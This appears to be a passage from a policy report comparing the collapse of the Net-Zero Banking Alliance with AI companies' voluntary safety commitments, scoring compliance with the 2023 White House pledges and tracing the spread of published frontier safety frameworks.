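In April 2025, after the American, Canadian and Japanese departures, members made a bigger concession by dropping the requirement to align their business with limiting global warming to 1.5°C. Sustainable Times' *Barclays Follows HSBC Out the Door, Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* describes this as a move from mandatory action to voluntary guidance, backed by an overwhelming majority of the 129 members. Exits then slowed, as ESG Today's *HSBC Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) noted, but resumed in July. The concession may have slowed exits for three months, or the banks under the most pressure may already have left.

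### Ten months of departures

| Date of exit | Banks | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 6 December 2024 | Goldman Sachs | 1 |
| 20 December | Wells Fargo | 2 |
| 31 December | Citigroup, Bank of America | 4 |
| 2 January 2025 | Morgan Stanley | 5 |
| 7 January | JPMorgan Chase | 6 |
| 17 January | TD, Bank of Montreal, CIBC, National Bank of Canada | 10 |
| By 20 January | Scotiabank | 11 |
| 31 January | Royal Bank of Canada (RBC) | 12 |
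| 4 to 25 March | Sumitomo Mitsui, Nomura, Mitsubishi UFJ, Norinchukin | 16 |
| March, exact day unclear | Mizuho | 17 |
| July | HSBC | 18 |
| 1 August | Barclays | 19 |
| 7 August | UBS | 20 |

Macquarie of Australia also left before July, which makes 21 large banks. A few smaller ones went too, including Triodos of the Netherlands.

At the start of August 2025, the alliance's website still listed 126 members, seven eighths of the number it had in October 2024. But the banks that left in 2024 and 2025 included its most prominent members and had held 39 per cent of its assets, according to Sustainability Online. On 27 August, the steering group paused all activities and asked members to vote on replacing the alliance with guidance (UNEP FI, 2025). The members agreed, and the alliance ceased operations on 3 October, according to Bloomberg's *Bank Climate Group Formally Winds Down After Wall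 Street Exodus* (2025).

### Politics, lawsuits and cost

Republican officials had been attacking the alliance for about two years before any big American bank quit. Nineteen state attorneys general, led by Ken Paxton of Texas, had opened an investigation two years earlier (Killough, 2025). Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, Goldman Sachs left a month later, and all six of the largest American banks had gone before the inauguration. The election is the obvious explanation for that timing. BlackRock, the world's largest asset manager, left a separate climate group for asset managers on the same day that JPMorgan left the banks' alliance (NYU Stern, *Big Banks and Asset Managers Abandon the Goal of Net Zero*, 2025). That group suspended its activities six days later. Two groups with different members failing in the same week suggests a cause outside both.

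The legal threat relied mainly on antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they sell. Republican politicians warned that membership could breach it, particularly if the alliance led banks to lend less to fossil fuel companies. They also planned to exclude financial firms from state business. A bank that sets a climate target alone is less exposed to the antitrust argument than one that sets it under rules shared with competitors. The UN's sister alliance for insurers stressed that its members made their commitments "unilaterally and independently", in the words of UNEP. The threat therefore gave banks a reason to leave the banking alliance even if they meant to keep their targets. It also made a stronger alliance riskier to join, because common deadlines and penalties would have looked more like an agreement to restrict lending.

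Few banks cited political backlash or antitrust risk when they left. BusinessWorld noted that none of the first five to leave cited the backlash. Bloomberg's *Goldman Decides to Leave World's Top Climate Alliance for Banks* (2024) quoted an unnamed source saying the bank mainly wanted to focus on mandatory reporting rules, particularly those of the European Union. Citi's *Statement regarding the Glasgow Financial Alliance for Net Zero* (2024) said Citi would focus on the alliance's parent organisation instead. These explanations may be partly true, but banks also had a reason not to cite antitrust risk, because doing so would have come close to admitting that the accusation had merit.

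Cost is another explanation. In Currency's *Banks retreat from climate change commitments* (2025), researchers who had interviewed people about the alliances argued that fossil fuels remained profitable, deep cuts in emissions were expensive, and the banks "didn't need much of a push". An analysis of fees from arranging loans and bonds in December 2024 found that each of the first five American leavers earned more from fossil fuels than from green energy. This helps explain why the banks put up so little resistance, but not why they left that winter, since fossil fuel lending had been profitable all along.

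The validation deadline fits the dates better. The four-year period for founding members ended around April 2025, so outsiders were about to start checking targets that banks had previously set and reported themselves. Stegeman (2025), writing as chief economist of Triodos, made a similar argument in *When climate commitments bite, banks retreat*. The link to validation is only inferred from the timing, though.

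Membership had improved banks' reputations. Sastry and colleagues found that after joining, a bank's rating for environmental, social and governance performance rose by more than half a notch (a full notch is the step from AA to AAA), and its environmental score rose by 0.77 on a scale of one to ten. This gain is worth less when politicians punish banks for belonging, and even less after the best-known members have left.

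### One shock or a chain of exits

The banks left roughly in order of their exposure to American politics, first the Americans, then the Canadians, the Japanese and a few Europeans with business in the United States. Either a common shock or a chain of exits would produce that order. Suppose membership gives each of the 21 banks a benefit of 0.1 per member, counting itself, and the election then imposes a political penalty for staying.

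| Banks | Political cost of staying | Benefit if all 21 stay | Benefit once the groups above have left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six American | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Six Canadian | 1.6 | 2.1 | 1.5 |
| Six Japanese and Australian | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Three European | 0.4 | 2.1 | 0.3 |

Only the six American banks leave because of the shock itself. The other 15 also leave, but would have stayed if the Americans had. If the political cost were above 2.1 for every bank, all 21 would leave without influencing one another, and the most exposed might still leave first. In Manski's formula, the strength of imitation *β* is about 0.71 in the first case, because 6 direct exits led to 21 in total, and zero in the second.

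The gaps between exits and the banks' own words help somewhat to distinguish these cases. The American exits came 14, 11, 2 and 5 days apart. The later gaps were shorter, which looks like a run, but Trump's approaching inauguration would also have bunched the exits together. *Top Canadian banks quit global climate coalition ahead of Trump inauguration* (Balu, 2025) reported that four Canadian banks then left on the same day, three days before he took office. They can hardly have been copying one another's announcements, although all four could have been responding to the American exits.

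RBC provides better evidence of influence. On 7 January its chief executive, Dave McKay, said that the alliance was in flux and questioned whether it was the right way to reduce emissions, according to Bickis (2025). RBC did not leave until more than three weeks later, so McKay was not justifying a past departure when he linked the bank's doubts to the state of the alliance.

Four big Japanese banks followed Sumitomo Mitsui out of the alliance within the month. It is hard to tell whether they were watching one another or facing the same pressure. The Japan Times (2025) attributed the exits in general to pressure on lenders operating in the United States and to a desire for more flexible targets.

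Imitation is most plausible in Europe. HSBC, Barclays and UBS left eight or nine months after the election, and after the alliance had relaxed its rules. ESG Today's *Barclays Exits Net Zero Banking Alliance* (2025) reported Barclays's explanation that, with most of the global banks gone, the alliance "no longer has the membership to support our transition". This closely fits a threshold, where a member leaves once enough others have left, though Barclays also had an interest in blaming others. The alliance still had more than 120 members, so Barclays was evidently counting only its global peers. UBS (2025), a founding member, said that it was withdrawing "like a number of our global peers" and that its own expertise had grown.

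Hartanto and colleagues studied the share prices of 102 listed banks between December 2024 and August 2025. Leaving the alliance had no significant effect on a bank's share price on average, although American leavers tended to do better than others. On several exit dates, however, the shares of banks that remained in the alliance fell. Hartanto and colleagues concluded that investors saw membership as more costly once the alliance began to lose credibility. A chain of exits depends on this kind of effect. But investors also learn from an exit how serious the political pressure is, and that news alone could have lowered the remaining members' shares.

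Yildirim and Vanwalleghem (2026), in *The rise and demise of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance*, found that founding members' shares fell by about 2 per cent when they joined, perhaps because investors expected the promises to cost money. Later signings and exits had no significant effect on share prices. The result for exits is hard to reconcile with the falls that Hartanto and colleagues found, unless exits affected prices only on particular days.

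The most likely account is that the election drove out the American banks, their absence helped to drive out the last European banks to leave, and both influenced the banks that left in between. But most of the alliance's 80 European members in January 2025 were still members in August. Departures seem to have influenced banks that competed globally with those that left, and to have had much less effect on the others.

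### Whether membership had changed lending

Sastry and colleagues examined lending by 331 banking groups in the euro area, of which 34 had joined the alliance. Members were much larger than non-members and lent a greater share of their money to mining, which includes coal, oil and gas (1.39 per cent against 0.47 per cent worldwide). The chemical companies in Responsible Care also started out dirtier than those that stayed outside.

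To separate the effect of joining from other changes, the study combined three comparisons: lending before and after a bank joined, lending to sectors the bank had and had not targeted, and lending by members and non-members. Suppose a member cuts its loans to oil companies by 5 per cent and its other loans by 3 per cent, while a non-member cuts them by 4 and 2 per cent. Both have cut oil lending by 2 percentage points more than other lending, so joining has made no difference. The study also compared loans from members and non-members to the same company, in case the company had wanted to borrow less.

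Researchers found no sign that members moved money away from the sectors they had targeted, and ruled out an effect larger than 2.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Members did not charge polluters more or expand their funding of renewable power faster than other banks. Companies that borrowed from members were no more likely to set climate targets, and their verified emissions did not fall.

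The study covers the alliance's first few years, and banks might have delayed the difficult cuts until closer to 2030. It also excludes the American banks that left first. Even so, its estimates are precise enough that a large early effect on European lending is very unlikely.

### Targets without the alliance

At the end of January 2025, every bank that had quit said its pledge to decarbonise still stood (BNN Bloomberg, 2025). Goldman Sachs promised to set goals for more sectors, according to ESG Post's *Goldman Sachs exits climate banking alliance*. Barclays kept its targets for financed emissions and its goal of raising $1 trillion for greener business by 2030. Such statements were easy to make on the day of an exit, and McCully expected some banks to weaken their policies later without announcing it. Counting the 2030 targets that survived unchanged would therefore be far more informative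 than these statements.

Earlier in 2025, while still a member, HSBC delayed a target for its own operations and supply chain from 2030 to 2050 and put its targets for lending to high-emission industries under review. Membership had not prevented the delay, and leaving did not require a bank to weaken its targets.

Banks abandoned the alliance, but many say they still set targets. The most important change, lending differently, had not measurably begun. The alliance's guidance is still public, and UNEP FI says it has helped almost 150 banks set more than 500 sector targets. CIMB, a Malaysian bank that sat on the steering group, said it would keep updating the material, according to Eco-Business' *As NZBA shuts down membership model, Southeast Asian banks reaffirm decarbonisation efforts*. The collapse removed the means of holding banks to their targets: shared deadlines, outside validation,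 and a membership list that would show if a bank was absent.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

The alliance lost about an eighth of its members before it closed. An agreement among nine frontier developers could lose a similar share if one company left, with no series of exits for anyone to observe or interrupt. But nine companies can talk to one another directly and try to keep a wavering member, which is much harder with 144 members.

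AI developers also face different legal exposure than the banks did. State officials threatened banks for belonging to a climate alliance, whereas state legislatures have backed the publication of AI safety frameworks. The argument used against the banks hardly applies to a developer that publishes its testing policy, because doing so withholds nothing from customers. It fits rivals that agree to delay their models much better.

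Frontier developers also write and amend their safety frameworks individually, so a company can weaken its own without leaving an alliance. The change may appear only as new wording in a long document, which rivals and reporters could miss much more easily than Goldman Sachs's exit from the Net-Zero Banking Alliance.

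## The White House commitments of 2023

Sixteen companies signed the White House's voluntary commitments on AI between July 2023 and July 2024. By the end of 2024, none had published enough to show that it was keeping all its commitments.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists eight commitments:

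1. Carry out red-teaming, in which staff and outside experts attack a new model to find out what harm it could do.
2. Share information with other companies and governments about dangerous abilities and attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Protect the weights of unreleased models. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model.
4. Reward outsiders for reporting flaws.
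5. Mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them.
6. Publish reports on what major new models can do, where they fail and how they did in safety tests.
7. Research risks to society, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.
8. Apply advanced AI to problems such as cancer and climate change, and help the public understand it.

None of the eight commitments required a company to hold back a model that did badly in its tests. Claims Journal (2023) pointed out that some called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

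### Which models the promises covered

In the July text, promises about particular models applied only to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier included OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), read this as covering only the next generation of models, which would exempt everything already on sale.

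The limit applied to the commitments on red-teaming, model weights, rewards for reporting flaws, marking content and public reports. A company well behind the frontier could have signed the July text and had nothing to do under those five commitments until it built a model more powerful than GPT-4. For the September signatories, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) changed the limit to models more powerful than the company's own best, which made the promise meaningful for weaker developers. The new text was looser in other ways. Companies had to red-team for a listed danger only where it was relevant to the model's abilities and use, and their contracts could limit what information they shared. Neither version named anyone to judge which of two models was "overall more powerful".

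### Thirty questions for sixteen companies

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a passage from the text. The seventh commitment, for example, became four indicators: whether the company empowers its trust and safety team, advances safety research, advances privacy and protects children. To score on the first, a company had to name such a team and show that it had resources or authority.

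The researchers used only material the companies had published by 31 December 2024, such as technical reports, usage policies and blog posts. They excluded leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of them independently scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (76 per cent). The whole team settled the rest. They scored each company on its flagship model or system and did not separately test whether it was powerful enough for the commitments to apply.

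| Company | Signed | Indicators met, out of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | 25 | 83% |
| Anthropic | July 2023 | 24 | 80% |
| Google | July 2023 | 23 | 77% |
| Microsoft | July 2023 | 22 | 73% |
| Amazon | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| Meta | July 2023 | 20 | 67% |
| IBM | September 2023 | 16 | 53% |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
| Salesforce | September 2023 | 15 | 50% |
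| Palantir | September 2023 | 14 | 47% |
| Cohere | September 2023 | 13 | 43% |
| Scale AI | September 2023 | 12 | 40% |
| Adobe | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Inflection | July 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Stability AI | September 2023 | 11 | 37% |
| Apple | July 2024 | 4 | 13% |

The paper's figures are inconsistent in places. Its text gives Palantir and Scale AI 36.7 per cent each, and the abstracts of its two versions give overall averages of 52 and 54 per cent. The figures above come from the grid of individual scores, which adds up to 256 points out of 480, or 53.3 per cent, matching the average in the body of the paper.

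The same grid gives the scores for each commitment, and allows a comparison of the July and September 2023 signatories.

| Commitment | All 16 companies | July 2023 group | September 2023 group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content | 92% | 100% | 97% |
| Public reporting | 64% | 76% | 61% |
| Research on risks to society | 55% | 71% | 41% |
| Sharing information | 53% | 75% | 38% |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 57% | 21% |
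| Society's greatest challenges | 35% | 43% | 33% |
| Rewards for reporting flaws | 34% | 71% | 6% |
| Security of model weights | 23% | 38% | 13% |

Security of model weights had the lowest average score, at 23 per cent. Palantir raised that average because it got full marks on the grounds that, as far as the researchers knew, it did not build frontier models. Without those marks the average is 17 per cent. Eleven of the 16 companies scored zero, and only Anthropic described a programme for detecting insider threats to its models.

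Every company published its model's capabilities, which also serves as advertising. All 16 also belonged to a body that develops safety standards, a consortium run by the government's US AI Safety Institute. No company met the indicator for helping citizens understand the technology. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had red-teamed for all the listed dangers, or that they regularly gave the government information they had not made public.

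### What a score based on public documents can show

A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, but the company may still have acted. Only the sixth commitment promised publication. A company may have good reasons not to disclose how it protects its weights, but Wang and colleagues noted that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weights, so some disclosure is possible.

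Points can also be misleading, because the researchers accepted companies' own accounts of what they had done and gave credit for a helpful step even if the company did something else that worked against it. Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse. Several companies earned the point for external red-teaming by taking part in one public challenge. The near-perfect result for marking content is also inflated, because half the signatories made no models that produce sound or images and received full marks by default. The average among the eight that did was about 84 per cent.

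The scores also have no baseline. A company that already ran a bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for reporting flaws) in June 2023 would get the same mark as one that started a bounty because of the commitments. The study therefore measures how closely signatories' published conduct matched their promises, but it cannot measure how much the promises changed that conduct.

Eight of the companies had published accounts of how they were meeting the commitments, and the researchers disputed some of these accounts. Meta counted publishing information about its models as sharing information with companies and governments, but the rubric required more than public disclosure. Salesforce cited its bug bounty but did not say whether the scheme covered its AI systems. When Melissa Heikkilä of *MIT Technology Review* asked the first seven signatories in 2024 what they had done, all but Inflection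 replied. According to Wang and colleagues, those replies also showed more progress on red-teaming and watermarks than on sharing information or public reporting.

### Why the early signatories did better

The July group averaged 69 per cent and the September group 45 per cent. One possible explanation is adverse selection, with latecomers signing to improve their reputations. The best evidence for this comes from schemes that reward people for reporting flaws. All seven July companies had some scheme that covered their AI systems, but only Adobe did in the September group. Such schemes are fairly cheap, and companies have little reason to hide them from the researchers they want to attract.

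But testing for adverse selection requires knowing how companies behaved before they signed, as King and Lenox did for chemical plants in Responsible Care, and this study scored every company at a single date. The companies also did not entirely choose when to sign. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) describes officials convening the second group, so those companies may have signed later only because they were invited later. Apple, which signed last and scored lowest, best fits the pattern of adverse selection, but it had only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

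Wang and colleagues suspected that the promises suited the July group's business better. The simplest version of this explanation, that the September companies scored badly because many items did not apply to them, fails. Removing those items widens the gap, because the researchers had already given full marks for most of them. These default marks make up 27 of the September group's 107 points but only 9 of the July group's 145. Without those items, the July group scores 68 per cent and the September group 38 per cent.

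The kind of company seems to have mattered more than the date of its signature. The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade association for developers of the most advanced models. They averaged 74 per cent, while the other companies averaged 41 per cent. Membership itself earned two of the 30 points, which explains only a small part of the difference. Inflection signed in July 2023 but was not a member, and its score was among the lowest, though this is only one company. The rubric required red-teaming for every danger on its list, whereas the September text had asked only for the relevant ones.

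The September companies may also have had less to disclose, or less practice at disclosing it. Both groups had more than 15 months, so time was not the problem, but vague documents lowered some scores. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but scored zero for red-teaming because it gave too little detail about them. Adobe and IBM lost points for the same reason. If every company that described such exercises had received credit, the September group's red-teaming score would have risen from 21 to about 46 per cent, and the July group's from 57 to about 70 per cent. Poor documentation therefore accounts for perhaps a third of the gap on that commitment.

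The difference between the groups is probably due mostly to the type of company and partly to thin documentation. Those reasons don't excuse the missing bug bounties as easily, and some companies may have signed mainly for the sake of their reputations.

### Counting signatures and counting adopters

The list of signatories grew from seven companies to 15 in about two months, and to 16 within about a year. When Apple joined, the White House said the company's signature was "further cementing these commitments as cornerstones of responsible AI innovation", according to The Washington Times (2024). An observer could have concluded from the number of signatures that the commitments were becoming an expected practice.

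Far more companies had public evidence of some practices than of others. The counts below exclude marks that companies received by default.

| Promised practice | Signatories with public evidence, out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Publishing what the model can do | 16 |
| Rewarding outsiders for reporting flaws in AI systems | 8 |
| Internal red-teaming across the main areas of risk | 7 |
| Publishing tests for severe dangers | 5 |
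| Any of the three measures to protect model weights | 5 |
| Regularly sharing non-public information with government | 2 |
| A programme to detect insider threats | 1 |

Suppose a company would start protecting its weights once eight others had done so. If it counted signatures, it would find 16 and think its threshold had been met, but if it read the other companies' documents, it would find only five adopters and wait. Some of the other 11 may have been protecting their weights without disclosing it, but the company could not count them.

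The later signatures also did little to commit other frontier developers. None of the nine companies that signed after July 2023 is among the nine in the *AI Safety Index*. Only four companies in the Index ever signed; xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai did not. The growth of the list is also not evidence of tipping among the companies that joined, because the White House organised the rounds. A government invitation to eight companies to sign on the same day is a common shock, which can lead them all to sign without any of them influencing the others.

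### After the change of administration

President Biden's executive order on AI was separate from the companies' voluntary commitments. The new administration rescinded the order in 2025, but, as Wang and colleagues observed, this did not undo the commitments. The companies had said they intended to keep them until regulations covering "substantially the same issues" came into force.

Within weeks, Anthropic had removed the 2023 commitments from its website. OODA Loop's *Anthropic quietly removes Biden-era AI policy commitments from its website* credits the discovery to The Midas Project, a watchdog group, and notes that Anthropic left up its pledges on AI-generated sexual images. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, then said the company still intended to honour its voluntary commitments, according to People of Color in Tech's *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And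 Discrimination From Website* (2025).

In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it was still running bug bounties, inviting outside experts to test its models and sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum. It linked this information sharing to the G7's code of conduct and to pledges made in Seoul. If that account is accurate, these practices continued after the promise was no longer publicly displayed. But there has been no comparable scoring of all 16 companies since the 2024 evidence, so it is unclear whether the lowest-scoring companies have caught up or stopped trying.

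It is also unclear which of the promises still apply. California's SB 53 overlaps with the commitment to public reporting, so a company could argue that this part of its promise has expired. The 2023 texts do not specify whether a state law counts, or who decides.

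## Published safety frameworks: from one company to a legal duty

In September 2023 Anthropic was the only AI company with a published safety framework. Twelve companies had one by March 2025, and since January 2026 California has required large developers to publish theirs. No other voluntary safety practice in AI has come as close to becoming a legal duty. Even so, by the end of 2025 eight companies that had promised a framework had published nothing that fulfilled the promise.

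### Twelve frameworks in eighteen months

The idea came from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR worked with Anthropic on the first framework, as Zhang, Kodama and colleagues recount in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2026).

| Date | Companies publishing their first framework | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic | 1 |
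| December 2023 | OpenAI | 2 |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind | 3 |
| Mid-2024 | Naver, Magic | 5 |
| By March 2025, mostly in February | Meta, G42, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, Cohere, Nvidia | 12 |
| April to December 2025 | None | 12 |

Naver is a South Korean internet company, and Magic is an American start-up that builds coding models. The first version of xAI's framework was a draft. METR counted twelve frameworks in the March edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and twelve again in December.

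Most of these companies were among the sixteen that had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024. In the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the companies repeated many of the White House promises, including red-teaming and protecting model weights. They also promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, which opened in Paris in February 2025. Anyone could check on that day whether a company had published one, which was never possible with the White House promises about security.

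Four more companies signed later: Magic, Nvidia and the Chinese developers 01.AI and MiniMax. Zhang and colleagues reported that eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had published no framework. The table combines METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index of published frameworks, with the Future of Life Institute's later check on two of those eight companies.

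| Signatory without a framework | Base | Latest recorded position |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | France | Nothing published by June 2026 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) | China | Nothing published by June 2026 |
| 01.AI | China | Nothing published by December 2025 |
| MiniMax | China | Nothing published by December 2025 |
| Inflection | United States | Nothing published by December 2025 |
| Technology Innovation Institute | United Arab Emirates | Nothing published by December 2025 |
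| IBM | United States | A summary of its existing practices, with no framework for severe risks |
| Samsung | South Korea | A framework for AI that runs on its devices |

Nine of the eleven American signatories published a framework, but only three of the nine from other countries did. Some of the eight signatories without one may have thought the promise did not apply to them, because the Seoul text covers only models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. IBM and Samsung could make that argument more easily than Mistral or Z.ai.

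A Chinese company that looks to its domestic rivals would also see little reason to publish a safety framework, however many American companies had done so. In December 2024, seventeen companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed a Chinese industry pledge to assess their models before release. Zhang and colleagues cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from such assessments. Chinese rules do require developers of public chatbots to pass a government security assessment before release, but it deals mainly with content, not catastrophes.

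### Copying, a deadline and coming law

Five companies published frameworks in the first sixteen months, seven more did so around the Paris summit, and then no others did for at least nine months. The timing of the burst suggests that companies were responding to a common shock, the deadline. If they had mainly been copying one another, adoption should have sped up as the number of frameworks grew. The plateau does not rule out imitation, though, because a cascade can also stop when the remaining firms have high thresholds.

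Imitation more plausibly explains the first frameworks after Anthropic's. OpenAI published three months after Anthropic, and Google DeepMind published five months after OpenAI, days before the Seoul summit. Neither had yet promised a framework by a fixed date. However, the British government had asked leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023, so both companies had at least one shared reason to publish besides Anthropic's example.

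Magic is the clearest case of a developer publishing a safety policy when no deadline or law required it to. It was not among the sixteen companies at Seoul, and it published its policy in July 2024, more than six months before the British government updated *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) to add signatories. Magic may have been copying the larger developers, or its founders may have believed in the idea. Because it is one small company, its choice is weak evidence of what a large one with more to lose would do.

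Upcoming regulation only partly explains which companies published safety frameworks. By February 2025 the European Union had passed its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models would begin that August. Mistral, a French company, was as exposed to the law as any other developer but had not published a framework, while G42, a company from the United Arab Emirates, had.

There is little evidence that staff persuaded a company to publish its safety framework. Safety researchers at several developers supported publication, but no public document shows that a company adopted its framework because employees threatened to leave or protest.

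A company can publish a safety framework to meet a deadline and still leave out what it promised to include. Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025) reported that most of the sixteen original signatories, including Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not met every part of their promise. Meta had published a framework by then and xAI a draft. xAI had said it would finish its policy within three months, but it missed that date in May and published the final version in August.

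### What the frameworks contain

The writer Holden Karnofsky called the promises in a framework "if-then commitments", meaning that if a model has a stated dangerous ability, the company must apply stated protections. He argued that companies could make such promises without agreeing on how soon the dangers would arrive.

Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then needs safeguards during development as well, even if it has no plans to release the model.

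Such a rule has changed a company's conduct at least once. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could not clearly rule out that the model had reached a threshold for weapons, so it strengthened the security of the model's weights and its defences against users who try to trick it into giving dangerous help, according to Zhang and colleagues. This response is much better evidence of a safety practice than the framework alone.

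METR identified nine elements that the twelve frameworks share to varying degrees.

| Element | Frameworks that include it, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Arrangements for accountability | 12 |
| Plans for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| When and how often to test | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
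| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests that try to draw out a model's full abilities | 7 |

These counts date from December 2025, before Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment, so the two figures for halting are probably too high now. Even then, the elements that every company included were among the easiest to promise, such as reviewing its policy. Stopping a release is harder to promise because it might seriously harm the company.

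Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42 included all nine elements. Amazon had eight, Magic seven, xAI six, Naver and Nvidia five each, and Cohere four. The frameworks' contents therefore converged strongly among most of the largest developers and much less among the others. METR noted that Cohere and Nvidia emphasised risks in particular uses of AI rather than catastrophes.

The frameworks also cover similar dangers. Eleven mention biological or chemical weapons, and six cover AI that automates AI research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft set one of their thresholds at nearly the same point, a model that substantially helps someone with a basic technical education produce a known kind of weapon. Under Meta's 2025 framework, the test was instead whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe. Read literally, that test depends on competitors' models, because a model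 cannot uniquely enable what another already allows.

In May 2024, few people seem to have read the frameworks closely. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked AI companies' safety policies, complained in *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)* (2024) that people noticed which companies had a safety plan but paid almost no attention to what the plans said. If he was right, a company could get most of the credit by publishing even a weak framework. By December 2025, however, *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) had scored each of the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

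The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that companies rarely expressed their thresholds in numbers, which makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a model has crossed one. They also criticised the decision-making rules. OpenAI's leadership can overrule its safety advisory group, and Meta's framework gives the board no power over releases. Two years after Seoul, the institute listed the frameworks of Anthropic and Meta as substantially implemented and those of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as in progress. A count of published frameworks therefore overstates how many companies were fully following one.

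### Signing the European code

In July 2025 the European Union published a code of practice for general-purpose AI. The AI Act imposes duties on developers whether or not they sign the code, which is one way to show compliance. Under its *Safety and Security Chapter*, signatories commit to create, implement and update a "state-of-the-art" safety framework and to notify the EU's AI Office of it. Many companies had already adopted such frameworks, and the code made them choose publicly whether to let a regulator hold them to the practice.

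| Company | Position on the code's safety chapter | Published framework |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon | Signed | Yes |
| xAI | Signed this chapter only | Yes |
| Meta | Declined | Yes |
| Mistral, IBM | Signed | No |
| Alibaba, DeepSeek, Z.ai | No public stance | No |

The positions of Microsoft, Amazon and IBM come from the *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article, and the rest from the Future of Life Institute.

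All seven companies with frameworks in the table had published them before the code was final, so signing it cannot have been why they published. xAI's choice to sign only the safety chapter suggests that it objected to the chapters on transparency and copyright more than to having a safety framework. Signing the safety chapter required fairly little more of a company that already had a framework.

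Meta said that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act, but it kept its own safety framework and later expanded it. Its refusal to sign the code is therefore better evidence that it did not want the code to determine the framework's contents than that it opposed publishing one.

Mistral signed the code but had still not published a full framework by June 2026. It may have given the AI Office documents that have not been made public.

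### Who objected when documents were missing

The best tests of whether developers were expected to publish safety frameworks before the laws took effect involve a closely related practice, publishing a model's safety results when the model is released.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and called it experimental. It did not include the usual model card, which describes a model's abilities and tests. A short card followed about three weeks later and a fuller one at the end of April. Journalists and AI policy specialists criticised both the delay and the thin first version. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter from the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul promises. They asked the company to say when it considered a model deployed and to set a timetable for publishing test results.

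The parliamentarians cannot have caused Google to publish the card, which had been out for months. They may have influenced Google's decision to release Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 with both a model card and a report on the tests its framework called for. But by then California had enacted a law requiring such reports at release from January 2026, so Google also had reason to prepare for that.

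xAI went further in July 2025 and released Grok 4 with no safety report at all. Boaz Barak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, called xAI's handling of safety "completely irresponsible", and Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the missing report reckless. xAI published a model card six weeks after the release, on the same day as its final framework. Rivals' employees had a competitive interest in criticising xAI. Even so, their complaints are the clearest sign that people inside the industry thought every developer ought to publish, which is the normative expectation in Bicchieri's account of norms.

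Google and OpenAI both excused their missing reports by arguing that the rule did not cover the model in question, rather than claiming that developers were free to publish nothing. Google called its model experimental, and OpenAI said that GPT-4.1, which it released without a report in April 2025, was not a frontier model.

The consequences were small, though. No customer is known to have cancelled a contract over a missing report, and no government fined anyone. The pressure also fell on a few famous American developers, while Mistral, 01.AI and MiniMax missed the Seoul deadline and attracted much less attention. Before 2026, publication was a weakly enforced expectation among the leading American companies, and there is little sign of any such expectation elsewhere.

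### Custom and negligence

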